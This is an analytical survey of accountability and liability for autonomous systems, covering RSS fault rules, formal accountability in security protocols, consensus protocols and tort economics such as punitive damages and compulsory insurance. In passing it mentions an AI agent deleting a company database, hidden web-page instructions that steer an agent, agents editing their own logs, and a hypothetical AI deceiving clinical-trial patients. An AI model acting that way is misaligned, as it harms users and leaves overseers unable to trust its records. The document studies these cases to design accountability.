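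*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) avoids fixed rules by learning from real driving how much each party tends to adjust its behaviour to keep an encounter safe. This can help a car predict what others will do, but it is a weaker basis for assigning fault, because what drivers usually do is not necessarily what they ought to do.

### Standards and regulation

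China adopted RSS most directly. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* lists a 2019 standard from the China ITS Industry Alliance that bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response on RSS.

The international engineering body IEEE took a more general approach in its standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022. The standard specifies which assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour a developer must consider in a given scenario, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it does not require RSS. The working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, states that perception errors are outside the standard's scope and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

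Weast, the Intel employee who worked with Koopman, chaired the group for more than two years. He stepped down in 2022, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a robotaxi company, became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022). A status report from IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but neither Mobileye nor Intel, and four unnamed non-voting companies. In April 2025, the group published guidance on applying the standard, including how to determine values for the assumptions. In May 2026, it published an amendment for additional scenarios and road users.

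Regulators have also written their own thresholds. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that take over driving on motorways. It uses two driver models to separate crashes that a system should prevent from those it could not be expected to prevent, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre. Neither model is RSS, but the study also simulated a driver who follows RSS for comparison.

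Slides published by SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving, give the regulation's rule for cars that cut in. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

speed difference / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The speed difference is in metres per second, and the 6 is a braking rate in m/s². At a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The system therefore has to avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but this rule doesn't require it to avoid one that cuts in 11 metres ahead.

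## Showing who broke the rules

Fault rules like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety settle a dispute only if someone can show afterwards who broke them. A car can record speeds and distances, but good evidence is harder to get when the parties may lie, share passwords or alter records. Computer security researchers study this situation.

Researchers are interested in accountability in the narrow sense, where the evidence must point to a rule-breaker and never to an innocent party, partly because security systems can't block every misuse in advance without also blocking legitimate use. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues) gives the example of a doctor who needs the records of another practice's patient in an emergency. A purely preventive system would keep her out, while an accountable one lets her in, logs her identity and reason, and leaves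 auditors to check later whether the emergency was real. This works best for harms that a penalty can deter and somebody can repair. For an AI agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, accountability can supplement preventive controls but not replace them.

### The judge and the verdict

Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition. It starts from a protocol, which prescribes what each party should do, and a goal that the protocol should achieve, such as a correct election result. A judge reads the evidence and issues verdicts. The judge can be a program that anyone can run on public data, so nobody has to trust a particular official. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, summarise the two conditions it must meet:

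- Soundness: every party the judge blames really did deviate from the protocol.
- Completeness: whenever the goal fails, the judge blames someone, as precisely as a stated policy requires.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A judge who never blames anyone is sound, and a judge who always blames everyone is complete.

Completeness concerns only failures of the goal, because many deviations do no harm and no judge can catch every deviation. For example, two parties can exchange forbidden messages in private. An earlier definition required the judge to catch everyone who deviated, but its designers admitted that only an auditor who blamed everybody capable of dishonesty could meet it.

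In the approval example, suppose the company keeps a list of records that people need, and employees must refuse any request to delete a listed record. The goal that no listed record is ever deleted can fail only if an employee breaks this rule, because deletion requires at least one approval. If the goal were instead that no needed record is ever deleted, it could fail while everyone obeyed the rule, because the list might be out of date. A sound judge would then have nobody to blame, so a protocol can provide accountability only for goals that its rules guarantee.

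### How precise a verdict must be

A verdict can name one party, name several, or state only that at least one of several is guilty. Suppose the company uses the one-approval rule, and the log contains signed approvals. It now has to choose a policy for what the judge must conclude when a listed record disappears:

| Verdict the policy requires | Problem |
|---|---|
| The first employee is guilty | Unsound if only the second approved |
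| Both employees are guilty | Unsound if only one approved |
| At least one of them is guilty | The judge need not find out which |
| Name either employee outright | The judge may ignore one of them when both approved |

The company can avoid these problems by writing a separate policy for each employee that blames her if the log contains her approval for a listed record. But such a policy just describes how the judge works, so it can't be used to independently check the judge. Künnemann and colleagues raise this objection to the 2010 definition for all cases where several parties misbehave. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) also notes that the definition takes its policies as given, and suggests deriving them from a theory of causation.

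Precision can also harm honest people. According to *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020), in one analysis of the voting system Helios, a voter's complaint that the system recorded her ballot incorrectly does not always lead to an unambiguous verdict. Kuesters and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids this ambiguity by ignoring voters who claim that they never received a required confirmation. However, a voter who really received no confirmation then has no remedy.

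The least precise useful verdict is that somebody broke the rules. Being able to reach this verdict is close to verifiability, the ability to check whether a goal was met. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting* describes accountability as a stronger form of verifiability because it also identifies the parties who misbehaved. Kuesters and colleagues proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. By comparing its remaining records with the list, the company can verify that a listed record is missing, but without signed approvals it can't tell who let that happen.

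### Checking a protocol by computer

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, replaced hand-written policies with a causal test. A group of parties caused a failure if three conditions hold:

- The failure occurred, and everyone in the group deviated.
- The failure would still have occurred if everyone outside the group had followed the rules.
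- No smaller group meets the first two conditions.

The correct verdict lists every such group. Suppose both employees approve the deletion of a listed record. Under the one-approval rule, each employee is a separate group, because her approval would have been enough even if her colleague had refused. Under the two-approval rule, the two employees form a single group, because neither approval is enough alone. When only one approval is required, neither employee is to blame under the but-for test, but each is separately to blame under this test.

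The second condition needs a limit on which alternatives the investigator may consider. Suppose a hospital's computer lets a doctor open a restricted file either by signing the request alone or by asking the chief of medicine to sign it too. If he and the chief collude and misuse the second route, only the doctor is at fault under the test as stated, because he could have misused the first route without her. Künnemann and colleagues therefore compare the actual events only with alternatives in which the computer handles the request by the same route, so that both are found at fault.

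To check a proposed judge, their software breaks accountability into simpler conditions. For a hospital with one doctor and a trusted computer that logs every request, the main ones are:

- Every possible log leads to exactly one verdict.
- If the log blames nobody, no improper access took place.
- The doctor can bring about improper access by breaking the rules, and nobody can do so if he obeys them.
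- An entry that blames the doctor can appear only if he broke the rules.

Each condition concerns what can happen in a single run of the protocol, so an existing program called Tamarin can check it. Künnemann and colleagues proved that all the conditions hold exactly when the judge always reaches the correct verdict. Each of their case studies needed 7 to 31 conditions.

The software caught mistakes in the researchers' first design for the hospital with two routes. The computer could treat a doctor's request for the chief's permission as a direct order. The chief's signature also identified the request only by a random number, so a dishonest doctor could later put the same number on a different request, and the chief would also be blamed on the basis of the log. The researchers fixed this by having her sign the whole request. A company that records approvals of an AI agent's actions could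 easily make the same mistake, for example by storing "approved request 17" without the exact command.

Another case study examined a protocol by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll that lets citizens check whether an authority, such as a tax office, applied the same secret policy to everyone. A later analysis found that any citizen could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues added signatures and a second sealed copy of the citizen's data, then used their software to confirm, in about an hour and a half, that the judge could hold both sides to account. But the judge still needed an outside source to establish whether the authority's answer was correct, because a dishonest party could fill the log with misleading entries.

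A more basic limit is that no judge can always identify everyone who caused a failure when parties can communicate privately, as Künnemann and colleagues showed in 2021. Suppose Bob secretly tells Alice to attack a system, and she would not have done so otherwise. The logs would look the same if Alice had attacked on her own initiative. A judge can still look for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Künnemann and colleagues prove that such a judge never blames anyone who followed the rules and always blames somebody when there is a failure, but instigators can escape blame. They consider this acceptable for deterring misuse but less so in court, where damages can depend on how many people were involved.

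### Punishment without identification

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, instead define accountability in terms of punishment. A party is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is some chance that it is, or could be, punished. It is punished if it ends up worse off than it would have been without the violation. Nobody has to identify the violator, or even know that a violation occurred.

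This is possible, for example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. A woman who values a painting at $100 bids $120, and her rival bids $110. She wins, pays $110 and is $10 worse off than if she had bid honestly and lost. The auction's rules punish her automatically, although nobody else knows how much she valued the painting.

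When somebody has to impose the punishment, the model needs a baseline for judging whether the violator is worse off. Feigenbaum and colleagues imagine that Bob steals a rare book, crashes his car, sells the book for $5,000 and wins $10,000 in a lottery. The baseline leaves out the theft and everything it caused, including the sale, but keeps the crash and the lottery win. A fine must exceed $5,000 to count as punishment. It must also result from the theft, so a fine for something unrelated would not punish Bob for stealing the book.

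This model covers anonymous settings where the judge-based definition works badly, but "some chance" is a very weak requirement. A one-in-a-million risk of losing slightly more than the violator gained would satisfy it. Künnemann, Garg and Backes object that whoever imposes a punishment still has to know whom to punish, which is true of fines but not of the auction. Feigenbaum and colleagues wonder whether "deterrence" would be a better word for what they describe.

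### Two conflicting decisions

Consensus protocols let a group of computers, called validators, agree on one version of a shared record, such as a list of payments, even if some of them cheat. Some of these protocols combine a judge's proof with an anonymous penalty. In networks such as Ethereum, each validator puts down a deposit. A protocol has accountable safety if, whenever the validators finalise two conflicting decisions, the evidence identifies at least a third of them as rule-breakers.

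Suppose there are n validators with one vote each, a decision becomes final once two-thirds of them have signed it, and no validator may sign two conflicting decisions. If two conflicting decisions both become final, the proof is short:

1. Each decision has at least 2n/3 signatures, so together they have at least 4n/3.
2. There are only n validators, so at least 4n/3 − n = n/3 of them signed both.
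3. Honest validators never sign both, and nobody can forge a signature, so everyone who signed both broke the rule.

With nine validators, each decision needs six signatures, and two groups of six share at least 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 members. The judge only has to compare the two lists of signatures and name the validators on both. This is sound because of step 3 and complete because of step 2. Somebody has to bring the lists together, because neither proves anything alone. The protocol can then take the guilty validators' deposits without anyone learning who owns them.

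The signatures are essential. If two validators authenticated their messages with a shared secret key instead, each could be sure that the other had sent a message, but neither could prove it to a judge, because either could have produced it. Many real protocols vote in rounds and let validators change their votes between rounds. A validator may then sign two conflicting decisions without breaking the rules, so the protocol needs exact rules for when a validator may switch, and evidence that shows whether it followed them.

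The proof also covers only what validators sign, not what they fail to sign. If four of the nine stop responding, only five remain and no decision can become final. The others can't prove that the silent validators are at fault, because a broken network would look the same. The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between the two problems:

| Signatures required, out of nine | Fewest validators caught after conflicting decisions | Silent validators needed to block all decisions |
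|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |

### What AI agents would need

Signing two conflicting decisions is an unusually easy offence to prove, because the two signatures are enough evidence. An AI agent could commit a similar offence by telling one employee that it has backed up some records and telling another that it has not. Most agent failures are harder to prove, and a judge would need exact rules, signed actions and complete logs.

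A program can check whether an agent followed the rule "Never delete a storage volume without two signed approvals", but many of an agent's instructions are likely to be too vague to check this way, such as "Delete only what you need to". Following checkable rules also may not guarantee that the goal is met. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses several add-on skills. Each skill passes its safety review, but together they break a regulation. If every supplier followed its own rules, a sound judge cannot blame anyone.

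Signatures matter most when agents pass work to each other. In an example from Künnemann and colleagues, a sender gives a value to a recipient and to a judge, and the recipient forwards it to the judge. If the judge receives two different values, either the sender or the recipient could be lying. If the sender must sign the value and the recipient must forward the signature, the recipient can't invent a value, so any mismatch proves that the sender signed two different values. An agent should sign the instructions it gives to another agent for the same reason.

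However, a signature shows only which key someone used. In these models, a party counts as dishonest if an attacker controls its key, even if the attacker stole it. If someone gives her key to a colleague who uses it to forge her approval, Künnemann, Garg and Backes count her as a joint cause of the violation, unless the colleague's attack never needed her key. PocketOS resembles the case where the key was needed, because the deletion depended on a token that the company had left in a file. A judge could blame PocketOS for leaving the token there only if a rule had required the company to keep it somewhere safer.

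A log is complete if nothing can happen without leaving an entry. The hospital's computer ensures this by carrying out only requests it has logged. This fails if an agent can reach its target by another route or edit its own log. Whoever keeps the log may also be dishonest. Certificate Transparency, a system that exposes improperly issued website certificates, addresses this by having independent auditors check the logs. Künnemann and colleagues verified a simplified version in which a log-keeper that shows different entries to different auditors can be held accountable. A company that stores its own agents' logs could regularly give copies to outside auditors, so that it can't secretly rewrite them later.

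Logs should include what an agent read as well as what it did. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page can act like Bob's secret message to Alice, and a log of actions alone would show that the agent broke a rule but not the instructions that led it to do so.

Hu and colleagues want much more detailed records, which they call provenance. These would cover every step of a task, including model outputs, calls to other software and messages between agents. They would also document what each company or person knew or should reasonably have foreseen. The "should have foreseen" standard is objective, so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor records. Hu and colleagues want the records to be available while the agent is still working, because reading a log after an irreversible deletion is too late to prevent it. They also propose a function that turns the records into shares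 of responsibility.

The researchers converted logs from four sets of agent tasks into a common format and trained monitors to predict, partway through a run, whether it would fail. The monitors did much better than both chance and a language model without special training. For tasks on websites, one monitor gave a failure risk of 0.51 when the agent typed a search that did not fit its task, and 0.43 when the agent left the site to use an outside search engine.

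Predictions like these could help someone stop an agent in time, but they are weak evidence of fault. Hu and colleagues interpret the poor search as a failure by the skill's developer to specify where the agent should look, and the visit to the search engine as a failure by the platform's operator to restrict it. The logs don't show that either company had such a duty. A risky step may also be permissible, and by the monitor's estimate, more than half of the runs that went to an outside search engine would succeed.

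### From the agent to a person

Even conclusive proof that an agent broke a rule may not show which human should answer for it. Suppose an agent's rules forbid it to request the deletion of any record on a list, and a signed log proves that it made such a request. Its user may have told it to. Its developer may have released an update that made it misread the list. A supplier's software may have given it an old copy of the list, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions to make the request. The signature is the same in all four cases, so a judge who sees only the request reaches the same verdict in each.

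A fuller log could distinguish between these explanations, but someone would still have to decide who should have prevented the problem. Künnemann, Garg and Backes say that accountability as they define it differs from legal blame, which also requires intent and foreseeability. A delegation token would show who authorised the agent, but not whether that person could have expected it to break the rule.

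Kroll argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems can and must be held accountable for what those systems do. This keeps people from blaming the machine, but it doesn't divide responsibility among them. Hu and colleagues propose a directory that links each technical component to the party that "developed, deployed, or maintained" it, but these can be different parties. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic developed the model, Cursor's makers built the agent around it, and PocketOS deployed the agent. A directory that named only one of them would settle much of the dispute over responsibility before anyone looked at the evidence.

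Companies could agree in advance that each agent's key belongs to a named company, which will take responsibility for everything signed with it. Proof that the key was used to break the rules would then be enough to hold that company responsible, but not to show that it was at fault.

The party that answers for an agent should also have a chance to explain. Cranefield and Oren note that accountability in the wider sense lets a party point to circumstances outside its control, and that it can lead to a correction, compensation or a change in procedures instead of a sanction. If hidden instructions misled the agent, for example, the most useful outcome may be a better filter for what the agent reads, even if the company that has to install it is not the one that agreed to answer for the key.

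## Penalties for harm

A company that agrees to take responsibility for an agent's key has accepted liability, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to prevent harm. Economists judge liability rules mainly by whether they lead people to take the right precautions, and largely set aside whether the party that pays deserves to pay.

### How much care is worth its cost

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A party spends x on care, and the probability p(x) of an accident falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm h, the best amount of care for society is the amount that minimises

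x + p(x) × h

Suppose a company can spend $100,000 testing an AI agent before deploying it, and the test would cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by $150,000, from $200,000 to $50,000. This is more than the test costs, so the company should run it.

Lawyers know this comparison as the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

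B < P × L

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this view of negligence is debated. When a precaution reduces a risk without eliminating it, P in the formula must be the size of the reduction, here 1.5 percentage points. A court that used the full 2% would require tests costing up to $200,000 to prevent $150,000 in expected harm.

Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. Under strict liability, the company's average cost is $200,000 if it skips the test and $150,000 if it runs it. If the court's standard is to run the test, the average cost under the negligence rule is $200,000 if the company skips it and $100,000 if it runs it, so the company runs the test under both rules.

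The rules differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose deploying the agent would earn the company $120,000 before these costs. Even with testing, the costs to society come to $150,000, so it would be better not to deploy. Strict liability makes the company bear the whole $150,000, so it does not deploy. Under the negligence rule, it spends $100,000 on the test, deploys the agent, keeps $20,000 and leaves others with an expected loss of $50,000.

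Courts also need more information to apply the negligence rule. A court can check whether a company ran a test, but perhaps not how attentively its staff read the results. Strict liability gives the company a reason to take both precautions. If a court sets the standard of care too low, parties will take only the care it requires. This could happen with AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an English rule under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. An industry with lax habits might then satisfy the standard.

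Market pressure can sometimes make developers take care without any threat of liability. If customers knew how risky each agent was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones. But if customers know only the average risk, a developer can't charge more for an agent it has tested more thoroughly, so it has no reason to do the extra testing. Market pressure also does nothing for strangers whom the agent harms.

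### Harms that nobody traces

The example so far assumes that the company pays whenever its agent does harm. Suppose instead that victims can trace only half of these harms to the company. Under strict liability, testing then reduces the company's expected payments by only $75,000, which is less than the test's $100,000 cost, so the company skips it. The test is worth its cost only if the company expects to pay for at least two-thirds of the harm.

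Courts could restore the incentive by doubling the damages in the cases that victims do trace. More generally, they would multiply damages by one over the probability that the company has to pay. But companies can influence this probability. With ordinary damages, an untested agent costs the company $100,000 in expected payments, and halving the chance of detection again would save $50,000. With doubled damages, the same reduction would save $100,000. A multiplier therefore makes hiding evidence more profitable, as well as taking care.

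Some harms go uncompensated even after they are traced. A victim who has lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit, even if the threat of lawsuits would have prevented many such losses at little cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this point to companies that deploy AI agents. It proves that they check their agents' work too little whenever they bear only part of the cost of failures, and predicts that their share will shrink towards zero where harms are diffuse or delayed.

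Uncertainty about causes can have the same effect. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. If five suppliers' software products are equally likely to have caused an agent's mistake, each is 20% likely to be the cause, so no supplier pays. Shavell describes an alternative, proportional liability, under which each supplier would pay 20% of the damages.

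### Parties that cannot pay

Multipliers fail when the company can't pay the increased damages. A company with $5 million loses at most $5 million, whether the court awards $10 million or $10 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

| Under strict liability | Expected payment without the test | Expected payment with the test | Saving | Runs the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harms traced, company can pay | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
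| Half traced | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | No |
| Half traced, damages doubled | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| All traced, assets of $5 million | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | No |
| Half traced, damages doubled, assets of $5 million | $50,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 | No |

The second and fourth rows are identical, which helps explain why economists long treated untraceable and insolvent defendants as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The example supports the distinction, because higher damages solve only the problem of untraceable defendants.

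Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved that negligence induces parties to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. If victims trace every harm, the company tests under strict liability only if it has more than about $6.7 million, while $5 million is enough under negligence. The threshold is lower under negligence because testing removes all of the company's liability, compared with only three-quarters under strict liability. Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money, though this reversal does not arise in an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to test.

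A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose, for instance by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts and regulators therefore have a reason to look at who controls an agent as well as who formally operates it.

### Weil's punitive damages

Every developer is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe, meaning it could not pay the full damages, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to avoid making the harm bigger.

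Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore wants courts to charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents of a similar kind. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives patients into taking part, and some fall ill. Those patients can sue for their injuries, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system it wrongly believed to be safe, and the same mistake might have caused much greater harm.

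*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from the risks too large to compensate.
- CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total expected compensable harm.
- EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the larger risk, and EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

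EP is an elasticity. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such an injury also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the larger risk by only 10%.

Punitive damages depend heavily on whether CT means the expected compensable harm or the harm that actually occurred. Suppose N is $600 million, and there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $20 million in compensable harm, all of it equally tied to the larger risk. The expected compensable harm is $2 million. If CT is $2 million, the victims together receive $6 billion in punitive damages after an accident, so the developer expects to pay the full $600 million on average. But Weil also suggests that courts can estimate how much compensable harm the system actually did. If CT is $20 million, the punitive damages after an accident are $600 million, or $60 million on average, so the developer faces only a tenth of the risk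 it created.

The first reading gives the right incentive, but a company may again have too few assets to pay. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, before any adjustment for the chance that no smaller accident occurs. Few companies could pay that much. Weil's current framework therefore includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

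Estimating N is the hardest part. Weil proposes testing, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be capable of taking it and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm from the routes examined gives a lower bound on the total. Juries would rely on what a reasonable developer should have believed at the time of training or deployment, much as a doctor is held to what they should have learned from the medical literature. Even under this standard, two honest experts' estimates of N could differ by a factor of a thousand.

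A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the elasticity term to discourage it. The term helps if some accidents still happen, because reducing CT without reducing N does not reduce the total, but a developer that prevents every compensable accident pays nothing. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability also works poorly for risks that give no warning and when one laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to hurry. American law would also have to change, because courts now require proof of negligence in most such cases and greatly limit punitive damages.

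### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If victims trace every harm, the company with $5 million expects to lose $100,000 when it neither tests nor insures. Testing and buying full cover at a fair price would cost it more, $150,000, because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

If the law requires full cover, whether the company runs the test depends on whether the insurer can verify it. An insurer that can verify the test charges $50,000 with it and $200,000 without it, so the company runs it. An insurer that can't verify the test has to charge the same either way, so the company skips it. In that case, insurance can make things worse, because an uninsured company with $8 million would have run the test to protect its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory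 Liability Insurance*, adds that these requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those of the nuclear power industry. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Their liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer. Insurance would be compulsory.

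Trout argues that a legal cap on developers' liability makes more money available to victims if it is set well above the developers' assets and backed by insurance, because insolvency already limits what developers pay. Premiums also turn a remote and uncertain cost into a definite, immediate one. Trout thinks this matters because the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the risk.

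Besides paying claims, nuclear insurers pool their capacity and send engineers to inspect plants. One insurer also requires membership in the industry's own safety body, which once took its unheeded warnings to a utility's board, leading to the dismissal of two senior executives. Trout expects AI insurers to play a similar role, since they would lack data on past catastrophes and would have to study how the systems work. This is plausible for a few large developers, but a developer may replace its model within months, whereas a reactor changes little between inspections.

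Trout also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would produce more care, and expects it mainly to reduce activity. In the standard model, reducing activity could be a reason for a higher cap, because some activities are too dangerous to be worthwhile even with good precautions. Trout defends keeping premiums affordable on the grounds that advanced AI benefits many people who do not pay for it. He looks to the government to handle risks that no insurer can cover.

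Insurance exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a study of how much courts will let companies pledge.

### Developers and users

Exclusive liability gives users of an AI system no legal reason to take care, although they can often prevent harm by keeping backups or limiting an agent's permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party able to reduce a risk will invest too little in doing so if it would bear none of the loss. Trout replies that users have less influence as systems become more autonomous.

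Splitting every loss in half also weakens both parties' incentives to take care. If the developer pays half of any harm, the test saves it only $75,000, so it skips the test, as it did when half the harms went untraced. Shavell shows that a rule based on fault avoids this problem. Under comparative negligence, two careless parties divide the loss, but if only one is careless, that party pays all of it. If the user takes proper care, a developer that skips the test faces the full $200,000 in expected damages. This rule requires courts to judge the conduct of both parties.

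*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a Colorado law passed in 2026 divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault when certain automated systems contribute to unlawful discrimination.

A contract between the parties can also undo the effect of a liability rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several other companies. Making the provider liable raises investment in safety directly but lowers it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on the kind of cost. In one case, the provider adds its liability to the access fee, and nobody's profits or safety investment changes. A legislature that moves liability to the provider may therefore achieve less than it expects if the provider's customers bear the cost.

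*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies minimum safety standards instead of liability, in a similar chain where a developer builds a model and a company adapts it. A weak standard can leave the final product less safe than no standard, because one party can respond by putting less effort into safety. Standards on both parties work best and can leave both better off, since each can count on the other's effort.

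### Fining the agent

In all these models, the party that pays also decides how much care to take. An AI agent cannot pay damages today. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the law treats it as property, so nobody can sue it. They describe a Roman precedent for giving it a fund. Enslaved people could not be sued either, but a master could let one manage a sum of money called a *peculium*. Creditors could claim up to the value of that sum, or the full debt if the master had ordered the transaction.

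A company could similarly set aside $5 million to cover harm caused by an agent. Victims could claim from this fund, but the arrangement would create another judgment-proof party. If the company's liability were limited to the fund, it would have the same weak incentive to test as the company with $5 million in the table. The Roman exception for orders would help where the company ordered the harmful act, but most accidents with AI agents do not happen that way.

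A fine could influence the agent's own decisions only if the agent took the possible loss into account. A developer could build it to count expected damages as a cost, but would then be choosing how much weight to give them. Taking a dishonest validator's deposit works even if the software ignores the loss, because the person or company that put up the money can change the software.

### Pledges that courts will enforce

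Companies can also set penalties for themselves by contract. Bauer's model concerns firms that sell expert work produced with AI and promise that a competent human can catch its mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but clients cannot see whether a reviewer still has the necessary skill, which fades when the system is usually right. A firm can make its promise credible by pledging to pay a sum L if the work fails, because that pledge would be too expensive for a firm whose reviewers had lost their skill.

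The pledge must satisfy three constraints. Let v be the value of the job and θ the probability that a client can prove a failure.

- L must be at least v/θ, so that clients recover their losses on average. This is the damages multiplier again.
- L must be no more than the capital that clients can reach, or nobody will believe the pledge.
- L must be no more than m × v, where m is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce.

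Suppose the job is worth $100,000 and clients could ordinarily prove 85% of failures. If the reviewer uses the same AI model that produced the work, both may miss the same errors. Bauer multiplies the 85% by one minus this overlap. With an overlap of 40%, θ is 0.51, and the pledge must be at least $196,000. A firm with $300,000 can make this pledge if the court will enforce a multiple of 4, but a firm with $150,000 cannot. No firm can make it if the court enforces only actual losses.

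Bauer combines the limits into one condition. If M is the smaller of m and the firm's capital divided by v, a credible pledge is possible when

overlap ≤ 1 − 1 / (M × 0.85)

For the firm with $300,000, M is 3 and the largest tolerable overlap is about 61%.

The unusual part of the model is that m is not fixed. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have refused to enforce a penalty clause only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that courts will accept working human oversight as such an interest, but only where pledges are strong enough to show which firms have it. That depends on the multiple people expect courts to enforce, which gives

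next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

Here F(m) is the share of cases in which a pledge works at the multiple m, and λ is the most that courts will add to actual losses, as a multiple of those losses. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If people expect a multiple of 2, pledges work in 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38. More pledges then work, and the multiple keeps rising until it reaches 4. If people expect 1.5, pledges work in only 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1. The dividing line between rising and falling is 1.77. For the United States, Bauer sets λ at 0, so the multiple is always 1.

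A loss of insurance can push the market past this threshold. If firms' capital falls to 1.5 times the value of a job, few pledges work, whatever the law allows, and courts no longer see an interest to protect. In Bauer's calculation, three periods without insurance are enough to bring the multiple to 1, where it stays even after insurance returns, while a single period does no lasting damage. When Bauer adds random changes in expectations, the market eventually recovers, but this takes an average of about 300 periods at one level of randomness and nearly 16,000 at a slightly lower one, and he has no estimate of the true level.

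Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify 17 theorems about the structure of the argument. They show that a self-consistent multiple always exists, and that a market below the dividing line stays below it as long as the law never becomes more permissive than it was before the shock. The Lean proofs do not cover the formulas for the number of such multiples, the tipping points or the recovery times.

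Bauer calibrated the numbers from legal sources and his own earlier papers rather than estimating them from data. The figure for England depends on one dispute, in which courts allowed a default interest rate four times the normal one. Other reasonable choices move the dividing line to between about 1.6 and 2.2. More importantly, Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would remove the effect. Firms can also avoid the doctrine by writing the pledge as a price adjustment, so the harm from a collapse is at most the cost of redrafting.

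Bauer discloses that he founded and manages a compliance consultancy, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and that he wrote and publishes a book for practitioners based on this work. He could benefit if companies came to value such pledges. This is a reason to check his choice of assumptions, although it does not affect the Lean proofs. He has published the code needed for such a check.

### European law in December 2026

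Bauer also summarises the European rules that affect how easily victims can prove their case. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving harm by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025 and has proposed no successor.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires defendants to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm. One presumption applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions with their own evidence.

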